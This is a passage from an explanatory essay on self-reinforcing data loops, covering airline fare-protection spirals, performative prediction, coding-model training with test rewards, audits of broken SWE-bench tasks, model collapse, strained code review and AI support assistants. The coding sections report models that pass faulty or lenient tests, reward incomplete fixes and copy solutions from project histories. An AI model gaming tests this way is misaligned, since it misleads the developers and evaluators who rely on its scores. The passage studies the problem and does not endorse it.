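Airlines have faced a simpler version of RealPage's problem, in which software learns from sales that its own decisions shaped. In this version the airline loses money, and researchers have worked out the mathematics.

An airline sells much the same seat at several fares. People who pay the high fare often book late, so the airline holds some seats back for them. The number it holds back is the *protection level*, and setting it is part of revenue management. A standard method, Littlewood's rule, compares the low fare, which the airline can get now, with the high fare multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare later. If the fares are $200 and $400, the airline keeps reserving seats until that chance falls to a half.

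### A forecast that falls with every flight

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 90 customers. All of them would pay $400, but they take the $200 fare whenever the airline offers it. The airline believes that low-fare and high-fare customers are separate groups, and it reserves as many seats for the high-fare group as it sold at $400 on the previous flight.

The system starts by reserving 60 seats for customers who will pay $400. The first 40 customers buy the cheap tickets and the other 50 pay $400, so the flight earns $28,000. The system records a high-fare demand of 50 and reserves 50 seats next time, which leaves more cheap tickets and fewer people paying $400.

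| Flight | Seats reserved (the forecast) | Sold at $200 | Sold at $400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $28,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $26,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $22,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | 0 | $18,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | $18,000 |

For six flights, the forecast is ten passengers too high, and the system lowers it each time. On the seventh flight, the system correctly forecasts that nobody will pay $400. If the airline had sold seats only at $400, it would have earned $36,000.

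The system's forecasts have become more accurate, but revenue has fallen by more than a third. Forecast accuracy can't show whether the policy is good, because the policy determines the sales being forecast.

Airlines often "unconstrain" their sales figures by adding an estimate of the customers they turned away. That would change nothing here, because all 90 customers fly every time. Unlike the lender, whose labels are selective, the airline has an outcome for everyone, but it wrongly assumes that customers who bought cheap tickets would not have paid more.

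The spiral may also stop at a number that looks sensible. Suppose 30 of the 90 customers book last and can't use the cheap fare because it requires a Saturday-night stay. The number of reserved seats then falls from 60 to 50, 40 and finally 30, where it stays. The flight earns $24,000, a third less than it could, but nobody has a reason to investigate because the forecast is steady at 30 high-fare passengers.

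### The published models

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) adds random demand. In its example, the low fare is 70 per cent of the high fare, and the plane again has 100 seats. The revenue manager expects an average of 75 low-fare customers, followed by 75 high-fare ones. In fact, an average of 50 customers want only the low fare, the next 50 would buy either, and the last 50 want only the high fare.

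The best protection level is 95 seats. Applying Littlewood's rule once to the manager's mistaken model gives 70, but if the manager keeps revising the level based on actual high-fare sales, it falls to zero, the worst possible value. The manager would do better to ignore the new data. If the high fare is $100 and each group turns up in exactly its average number, reserving 95 seats earns $9,850, reserving 70 earns $9,100, and reserving none earns $7,000.

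*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, the journal version by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), gives conditions under which the spiral occurs. It isn't inevitable, because Littlewood's rule is correct if no customers are flexible, low-fare customers all book first, and the airline can count everyone who wants the high fare. The models are stylised and do not estimate how much any real airline lost, but Kleywegt and his co-authors wrote that some practitioners already knew of the effect.

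The assumption of separate groups probably did less harm when strict ticket conditions kept business travellers off cheap fares. FlightGlobal reported that low-cost competitors, simpler fares and the erosion of these "fences" had made the old models vulnerable. A 2025 paper, *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand*, still sets out to avoid the same spiral, by dropping the assumption that demand for each fare is independent.

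### Performative prediction

The airline example is a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave the idea its general form. The effect can also make a forecast wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a recommended driving route that becomes congested because so many people take it.

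Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that it would itself produce. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that the current one produces, so retraining on that data gives no reason to change the model.

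*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the risk at an optimal point is never higher than at a stable one. But *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) points out that a model can be optimal or stable without being both.

In the first airline example, θ is the number of reserved seats, r, which is also the forecast. High-fare sales are r − 10, or zero if r is below 10. If the loss is the squared forecast error, retraining leads to the stable point r = 0, which is also the performative optimum because the error there is zero. If the loss is forgone revenue, however, the optimum is r = 100. An airline that starts there sells 90 seats at $400, concludes that it reserved ten too many, and starts cutting its reservations toward zero. The theory can therefore help the airline only if the chosen loss reflects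 what the airline wants.

Much of the later work is about when repeated training settles down. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyzes a learner that receives one new case at a time and must decide whether to deploy an updated model immediately or collect more data first. Deploying too eagerly can shift the data so much that training fails to settle, but the learner can't reach a stable point without deploying.

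*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result. Any algorithm with *sublinear regret* converges to performative stability, however the data respond to the model. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average loss per round eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, or falls below it. The result is useful to an owner who wants to avoid constant retraining. But convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the airline's system was stable at $18,000.

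A model's owner may also want to know whether the model or the outside world caused a change in the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* addresses this by looking for drift caused by the model's own predictions. The distinction would have helped the airline, which mistook each drop in high-fare sales for a drop in demand.

### Forecasting what customers choose

Airlines can correct this error by modeling customer choice instead of treating high-fare demand as a fixed quantity. A customer-choice model estimates how many people want to fly and what they would buy from a given set of fares. To train one, the airline has to record which fares were open when each booking was made.

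On the first flight of the example, those records would have revealed the mistake. All 40 customers who came while the $200 fare was open chose it, and all 50 who came after it closed paid $400. By the sixth flight, every customer finds the $200 fare open, so a choice model trained only on such flights could not estimate what people do when it is closed. The airline would have to close it on a few flights to find out, just as a lender has to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

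Airlines can also change how they measure forecast error. *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* proposes comparing forecasts with past bookings conditional on the fares that were open. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, minimising this conditional error maximises revenue, and supports the proof with simulations. In the example, though, even the conditional error would be zero on the seventh flight, because the airline only ever offered one set of fares.

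Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010) point out in *Choice-Based Revenue Management* that choice models can also account for customers' preferences for particular departure times and routes. Amadeus, which sells software to airlines, describes a newer design that starts from the price in the existing system and adds a learned correction. The software can also experiment with prices where past data are scarce or prices have varied too little, as is the case for an airline at the bottom of the spiral.

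### A live trial at Iberia

Talluri, Castejon and colleagues (2009), in *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system*, tested a choice-based prototype on real flights at Iberia, the Spanish airline. They distrusted simulations because these favour whichever model resembles the one generating the simulated customers.

For nine months, control of the test flights rotated weekly among four methods: the prototype, systems from two vendors, and Iberia's existing combination of software and analysts. The first three ran with almost no human attention. The biggest organisational difficulty was keeping analysts from interfering during the prototype's weeks.

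Talluri and his co-authors first measured growth in revenue per seat from the same weeks a year earlier. One of the vendors' systems had the highest growth, at 18.3 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for the existing process and 15.4 per cent for the prototype. They then subtracted the growth on other Iberia flights in the same markets, which the existing process had controlled throughout. This reversed the order, putting the prototype 6.0 percentage points ahead of the comparison flights, the existing process 2.2 points ahead, and the vendors' systems 1.8 and 1.2 points ahead.

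The existing process ran the flights on both sides of the comparison that produced the 2.2-point gap. The gap may be due to chance, or to analysts taking more care with flights they knew were part of a test. Either way, differences of a point or less between the other methods mean little.

The prototype's lead is larger, but each method had only about nine weeks of data, and the people running the trial had developed the prototype. A test flight could also gain by taking passengers from the airline's other flight that day, which would exaggerate the difference by raising one flight's results and lowering the other's. If the lead was real, automation alone doesn't explain it, since the vendors' systems were automated as well. The trial was also too short to rule out a slow spiral.

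### When people overrule the forecast

A person who understood the market might stop a spiral early. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes a similar decline in stock control, in which a firm runs out of a product, mistakes its low sales for low demand, orders less and runs out again. The paper concedes that its simulation is unrealistic because any inventory manager would use judgement to correct such forecasts.

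Wittman writes in *Demand change detection in airline revenue management* that airline analysts often spend a significant portion of their time finding and fixing forecast errors. Franses (2010) writes in *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts* that airline forecasts rest mostly on expert judgement, and that forecasting research frequently finds experts to be biased but still more accurate than models.

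But people can intervene too often. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Staff had adjusted 75 per cent of them, which was too many, although large adjustments tended to help. That makes sense if people save large changes for when they know something specific.

Accuracy is a poor test of an override when the forecast affects sales. Suppose an analyst sees the forecast of zero for the seventh flight and raises it to 60. The airline then sells 50 seats at $400, so her forecast is off by ten, while the system's would have been exactly right if she had left it in place. A review based on forecast error would count the override against her, even though it raised revenue by $10,000.

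Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit instead, in an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts where merchants could override a data-driven tool (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020). On average, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. The merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

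A plausible reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need it. For an old part, the tool already has years of data. The result comes from one retailer in another industry, so it can't show whether airline analysts help. It suggests that a firm should find out where overrides help before it restricts them everywhere, or discourages them as RealPage allegedly did.

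There is little direct evidence on airline analysts. Bacon, in *Why being passive can be unhealthy for revenue management*, mentions an old study, which he does not name, in which analysts' interventions often reduced revenue. Airlines may also lack the records to check. Reuters Events' *How to forecast more accurately* reports that when an analyst overrides the automated forecast, the original is often not saved. Saving both would be an easy improvement, but the airline would still see only the sales that followed from the forecast it used. To compare profits, it would have to alternate between the two, as Iberia did, or choose at random which overrides to apply.

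Some airlines have used analysts' overrides as training data. According to Reuters Events' *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management*, easyJet described a system that learns from these overrides so that it can later make similar adjustments without the analysts. This is a simple form of the codifier's curse. The system will also learn the analysts' bad habits unless the airline first works out which overrides raised revenue.

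## Software: automated tests as a source of training data

A software company can find out whether a program works by running it, often within seconds. AI developers use this to train models that write code. The model writes a program, automated tests run it, and the result becomes the label. This is the most direct form of the data loop, because nobody has to wait for a borrower to repay or a clerk to press "approve", or close a cheap fare on a real flight to learn what customers would have paid.

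### One round of training

The method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and in RLVR the reward comes from an automatic check.

Suppose a model reads a bug report and writes eight attempted fixes. Two pass the tests and get a reward of 1 each, and six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards around the mean, is 0.43. A common version of the method subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Each passing attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7, and each failing attempt about −0.6. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these weights.

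A success gets more weight when it is rare. If only one of the eight attempts passes, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the round. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

Unlike the wholesaler's database, the tests provide an answer that can differ from the model's. How independent that answer is depends on who wrote the tests. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the task the same way in both.

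### Why cheap checks matter

In Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, the starting point is that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. From this Wei derives a rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("Whatever is easy to verify, AI will end up doing"), lists his five conditions for easy verification:

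- the answer is objectively right or wrong;
- a check takes seconds;
- many candidate answers can go through the check at once;
- the result closely tracks real quality;
- the reward is continuous, so it can rank answers from better to worse.

Software meets the first three conditions well. If a test takes ten seconds, one computer can return 8,640 results a day. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Tests often give only a pass or a fail, although a developer can award partial credit when a program passes some of them.

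Nobody has measured Wei's rule of thumb, but it fits the way the training works. It also explains why companies might invest in writing thorough tests in advance. In the model by Catalini, Hui and Wu, doing so turns verification into execution.

Coding tools can supply another kind of label, because programmers accept some of the suggested code, edit some and delete the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's logs from two such tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The logs record how many lines the tools suggested or wrote and what share developers accepted. Such records could help train a later version, but their existence doesn't show that vendors use them that way.

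A programmer's acceptance of code is weaker evidence than a good test, since the programmer may accept the code without reading it and rewrite it an hour later. An edit is more useful because it shows what the programmer wanted instead. If vendors train on edits, skilled programmers face the codifier's curse.

### When the tests are wrong

When a test rejects correct code, training makes the model less likely to write that code. Suppose four of the eight attempts fix the bug, but the tests require a function name that isn't in the bug report, and only one of the four happens to use it. That attempt gets a weight of +2.6. The other three correct fixes get −0.4, the same as the four that don't work. Over many rounds like this, the model learns to guess the habits of the people who wrote the tests.

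When bad code passes a test, training rewards it. Suppose two complete fixes and two incomplete ones pass, and the other four attempts fail. Each pass has a weight of +1, so training encourages the incomplete fixes as strongly as the complete ones. If incomplete fixes are easier to write, they may come to outnumber the complete ones, and the pass rate will rise as they do.

Two audits by OpenAI show how common such faults can be, even in tests that experts have reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. In the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve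 consistently in 64 runs.

They found serious faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description left out. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

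The 138 problems were not a random sample, because models are more likely to fail faulty problems. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was invalid. The two reviews may have applied different standards, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate depends on how strict the assessment is.

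Faulty tests also favour models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not require. The model's written reasoning included when the parameter was introduced, which it had learned from the project's release notes. A model that could solve the problem as described but had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

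OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of all the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

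The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have guessed the missing details or benefited from lenient tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after discovering this.

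The engineers and the AI agents differed most over lenient tests. The engineers identified these as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that AI reviewers may overlook tests that would reward bad code.

Both audits concern benchmarks, so they can't show how many tests in AI companies' private training sets are faulty. But the causes OpenAI describes would apply to any training tasks built in the same way. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the bug report doesn't include. Faulty tests also matter more in training, where they change the model's later behavior rather than only distorting a score.

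### Model collapse

Tests also filter the code that a model produces before its successor trains on it. Without such a filter, repeated training on a model's own output can lead to *model collapse*, in which successive versions lose variety and accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports their finding that rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed.

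A technique can disappear from the training data by chance alone. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs use an unusual but valid technique, and its successor trains on 100 of the model's programs chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 uses the technique is about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor has no examples to learn it from, and neither does any later version that trains only on the successor's output.

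Keeping the old data largely prevents the loss. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates results for a simple case in which each version fits a bell curve to samples from the last one. The variance, which measures spread, shrinks to zero if new samples replace the old ones. When they are instead added to the old ones, including the original real data, the average variance settles at about 98 per cent of its original value with 100 samples a round.

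Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is in practice. *Context Collapse* cites a result in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model improving, but also cites critics who argue that many of the worst scenarios depend on unrealistic training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome also depends on how good the first model was and how much real data remains.

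### How good the filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect filter is good enough. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the filter keeps a correct answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training on the kept answers succeeds if p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The limit p* is the error rate at which half of the kept answers are correct. With no filter, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 0.5. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 700 are wrong. A filter that keeps every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones leaves 300 correct answers and 175 wrong ones, so the next model can learn the right pattern. Here p* is 0.8, which is above the error rate of 0.7.

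If the filter also rejects 70 per cent of the correct answers, only 90 remain alongside the 175 wrong ones, p* falls to about 0.55, and training fails. If it rejected the same share of correct answers but kept only 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 90 correct answers would remain alongside 35 wrong ones, and training would succeed again. A strict test can therefore still be useful if it passes a much smaller share of incorrect code than of correct code.

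The theorem assumes unlimited data and questions with only two possible answers, so accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at p*. Programs can be wrong in many ways, so the threshold for code may be different. A set of tests may also catch 95 per cent of all bugs but miss every bug of one kind, which leaves the training data for that kind of problem unfiltered.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to find the eigenvalues of a matrix. Its usual answer was accurate to within 1 per cent in 20.2 per cent of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4 per cent of cases, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate in only 19.2 per cent, so the model's own ratings were a poor way to pick out good answers. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy.

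A more capable model can be worse at filtering training data. In a news-summary experiment, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using Llama-3 to choose among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama-2 to choose among its own summaries worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn from.

### Learning the filter's mistakes

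Over many rounds of training, the filter's bias can matter more than the data the model started with. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly generates data, keeps what a filter, or "verifier", accepts and retrains on it. In the paper's mathematical setting, the model ends up at the verifier's best estimate of the truth, called its "knowledge center", even if that estimate is wrong.

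Suppose the right answer is 10, but the verifier accepts answers around 11. The model starts at 8, and each round of training moves it halfway towards 11.

| Round | Model's answer | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| Eventually | 11 | 1 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, though it remains better than at the start. If it had started at 10.5, every round would have made it worse. A developer who measured progress with the same verifier would see steady improvement in both cases.

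Yi and colleagues found similar early gains when they trained an image model on handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images and was retrained 40 times on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated best. With a strong verifier, its score improved to 21.2 (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But that verifier had been trained on all 60,000, so the real data still influenced the model indirectly. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

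A narrow filter can cause collapse even when the developer keeps all the old data. Qiao and colleagues prove this for a filter that always keeps the samples nearest to one target. The model's output moves towards the target and its variety shrinks to zero. They are concerned with hospitals and banks that can't pool their records, so each institution checks synthetic data against its own unrepresentative sample. A bank with few agency nurses among its customers might discard realistic synthetic records of nurses because they look unusual. Qiao and colleagues partly remedy this by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records.

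Unlike these models, reinforcement learning uses failures as well as passes, and, as Yi and colleagues point out, it tries to maximise a reward rather than recover the true pattern in the data. The theory is therefore only a guide to what RLVR will do. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a preprint, makes the connection more directly, arguing that checking each answer does not eliminate collapse but moves it towards the verifier's errors. It adds that developers can at least measure those errors by testing the verifier on difficult cases kept out of training.

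### Human review under load

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that the tests miss, if they have time to read the code. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

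| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but not all of that was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and arrived at a main estimate that the tools raised output by a factor of 1.46. This estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Pull requests also became larger, which suggests that developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

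The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterward. By a rough calculation, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. Reviewers were commenting on more code in total, but they could not keep up with the growth.

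Other evidence on whether AI-written code gets less attention is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests written by people using AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to be reviewed by a person, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after their first human review.

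*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. The human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI use. The strain on reviewers may therefore affect all code, not only code written by AI.

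### What merge and revert rates can show

At He and colleagues' company, the merge rate and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes both fell slightly. If weaker review had let through many changes that broke the product immediately, developers would probably have reverted more changes. Bug fixes were also not especially common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

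The merge rate measures little beyond that, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they approve everything, it reaches 100 per cent however bad the code is. A revert is closer to a real outcome, but it happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. The share of reverts also falls if pull requests grow faster than reverts do. At this company, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times.

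A faulty change that nobody has noticed therefore counts as merged and not reverted, just like a good one. If used as training labels for coding models, such records would have the same weakness as the wholesaler's "approved" invoices. Engineers could estimate how many faults get through by auditing a random sample of merged changes, provided they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written or approved each change.

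Code review also helps programmers learn from each other. If a junior programmer's change is approved without comment, they learn only that it was acceptable, and a reviewer who approves it without reading it learns nothing about the code. These figures measure attention rather than skill. A trial of AI help among programmers has tested skill more directly.

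## Customer support: experts supply the data, and what workers keep when the AI is off

At one American software company, an AI assistant learned from the chats of the best customer support agents and passed their methods on to the rest. The assistant sometimes broke down, which let researchers test how well the agents worked without it.

### An assistant that learned from the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem.

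The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which its supplier trained further on past chats. The supplier labelled each chat with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. It also marked the chats of agents whom the company rated as top performers, so that the model would favour what those agents tended to say. During a chat, the assistant suggests replies and links to technical documents, and the agent decides what to send. The assistant suggests nothing if it has too little training data on a problem.

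Like a loan repayment, a solved problem is a real outcome, but it can't show whether a different reply would have worked sooner.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the compulsory training sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of users, so agents on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors could therefore compare the change in each agent's work with the change among colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant.

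Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, which could distort the comparison if they picked agents who were already improving. Using the team's start date instead of each agent's own gave a larger estimated gain. The company also ran a small randomised pilot, but the researchers could identify only the 22 agents who had received the assistant, not the control group. Compared with other colleagues, those 22 improved by about as much as agents did in the main study.

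### Large gains for novices, none for the best

The agents who used the assistant had solved about two problems an hour before they got it, and it raised that rate by 15 per cent. Chats became almost four minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed on average.

The gains differed widely between agents. Those in the lowest fifth by skill solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while those in the top fifth solved no more than before. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

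The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents, or that they may have accepted its adequate replies when they could have written better ones. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also found opposite effects among agents, with response times falling by about 12 per cent in one fifth of them and rising by about 9 per cent in another fifth.

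### Fewer new answers from the best agents

Top agents' chats continue to supply training data after the model is deployed. When a top agent sends a suggested reply, the next version can learn the earlier model's words as if she had written them. Agents adopted 38 per cent of suggestions on average. If a top agent sends 1,000 replies a month, and the assistant makes suggestions for 650 of them, she would adopt 247 at that rate. About a quarter of the replies credited to her would then have come from the model.

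As they gained experience, the best agents increased their use of the AI's suggestions as fast as weaker agents did, even though following them slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the most skilled workers contribute fewer original answers, later versions of the model may be worse at solving new problems.

Strong and weak agents' chats also became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Weaker agents' writing changed the most, presumably as the company intended. But as with RealPage's rents, a model learns less about the alternatives when fewer people try them.

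Several things limited the damage here. The chats still had a result, and the assistant gave no suggestions on unfamiliar problems, so agents had to find their own answers where the model most needed new data. Agents who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. The study therefore showed no sign of decline, but it has few observations of anyone more than five months after they started. The company's product was also fairly stable. Where products change quickly, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors note, an assistant might promote outdated practices, much as the invoice model kept approving the abolished surcharge.

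The agents' pay gave them little reason to supply new answers. They typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Managers estimated the bonuses at 20 to 40 per cent of take-home pay. An agent who spent an extra 20 minutes working out a better solution would have hurt her figures, while the company and the colleagues who later received her answer as a suggestion would have benefited. The study mentions no separate payment for training data, and raises the question of whether and how companies should pay workers for it. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already had skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

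### Paying experts for training data

AI companies also hire experts specifically to produce training data. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported in October that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train OpenAI's models in a project code-named Mercury. The Bloomberg article relies on internal documents and an unnamed person familiar with the work.

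The contractors earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel for deals such as restructurings and stock-market listings. Each was expected to submit one model a week. A reviewer sent back comments, and the contractor fixed any problems before the model went into OpenAI's systems. If each model took ten hours, which is a guess, 100 contractors working 50 weeks a year would supply 5,000 models for $7.5 million. A well-funded AI company could probably afford this kind of data easily.

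Unlike the support agents, these experts chose to sell their knowledge and got paid for it. The codifier's curse also affects them differently, because former bankers have already left the jobs that the software may replace. Most of the harm would fall on people who come after them, though the MBA students who also took part may be harmed themselves if they hoped to go into banking.

Unlike with the support chats, it may take years to learn whether the forecasts in a financial model were any good. Within days, a reviewer can check whether the model is complete and follows the industry's conventions, which extend to margin sizes and italic percentages. An AI trained on such work would learn what experienced bankers consider a good model. The contractors also had early access to the AI they were helping to train. If they used it to build their submissions, the expert data could include some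 of the AI's own habits.

OpenAI said only that it works with many kinds of experts, whom outside suppliers recruit and pay, to improve and evaluate its models. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the project would probably change junior bankers' work but not necessarily reduce their number yet. These reports describe the project's pay and scale in October 2025, when it was still collecting data, so they can't show what later happened to junior bankers. Analysts who check the AI's financial models instead of building their own may or may not still learn the trade. Tests of what people can do without AI address that question more directly.

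### Support agents during outages

The support assistant's outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One happened on 10 September 2020, when an engineer at the supplier crashed the assistant while testing how much traffic it could handle. Because the researchers did not know which chats had solved the customer's problem, they measured how long the chats took.

Compared with before the assistant was introduced, chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter when it was working and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. By these figures, agents were faster without the assistant than with it, which is hard to believe. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that the estimates are noisy and that customers may have brought different problems during outages. Some outages also affected only some agents, so a few of the chats counted as unassisted may have had suggestions.

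Agents who lost the assistant a month after getting it were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and not among those who had often ignored them. We would expect this if agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may simply have been keener to improve.

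The outages are some evidence that agents stayed faster without the AI. They don't show that unassisted agents solved more problems, or how the best agents, whose quality had slipped, performed without it.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, and doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

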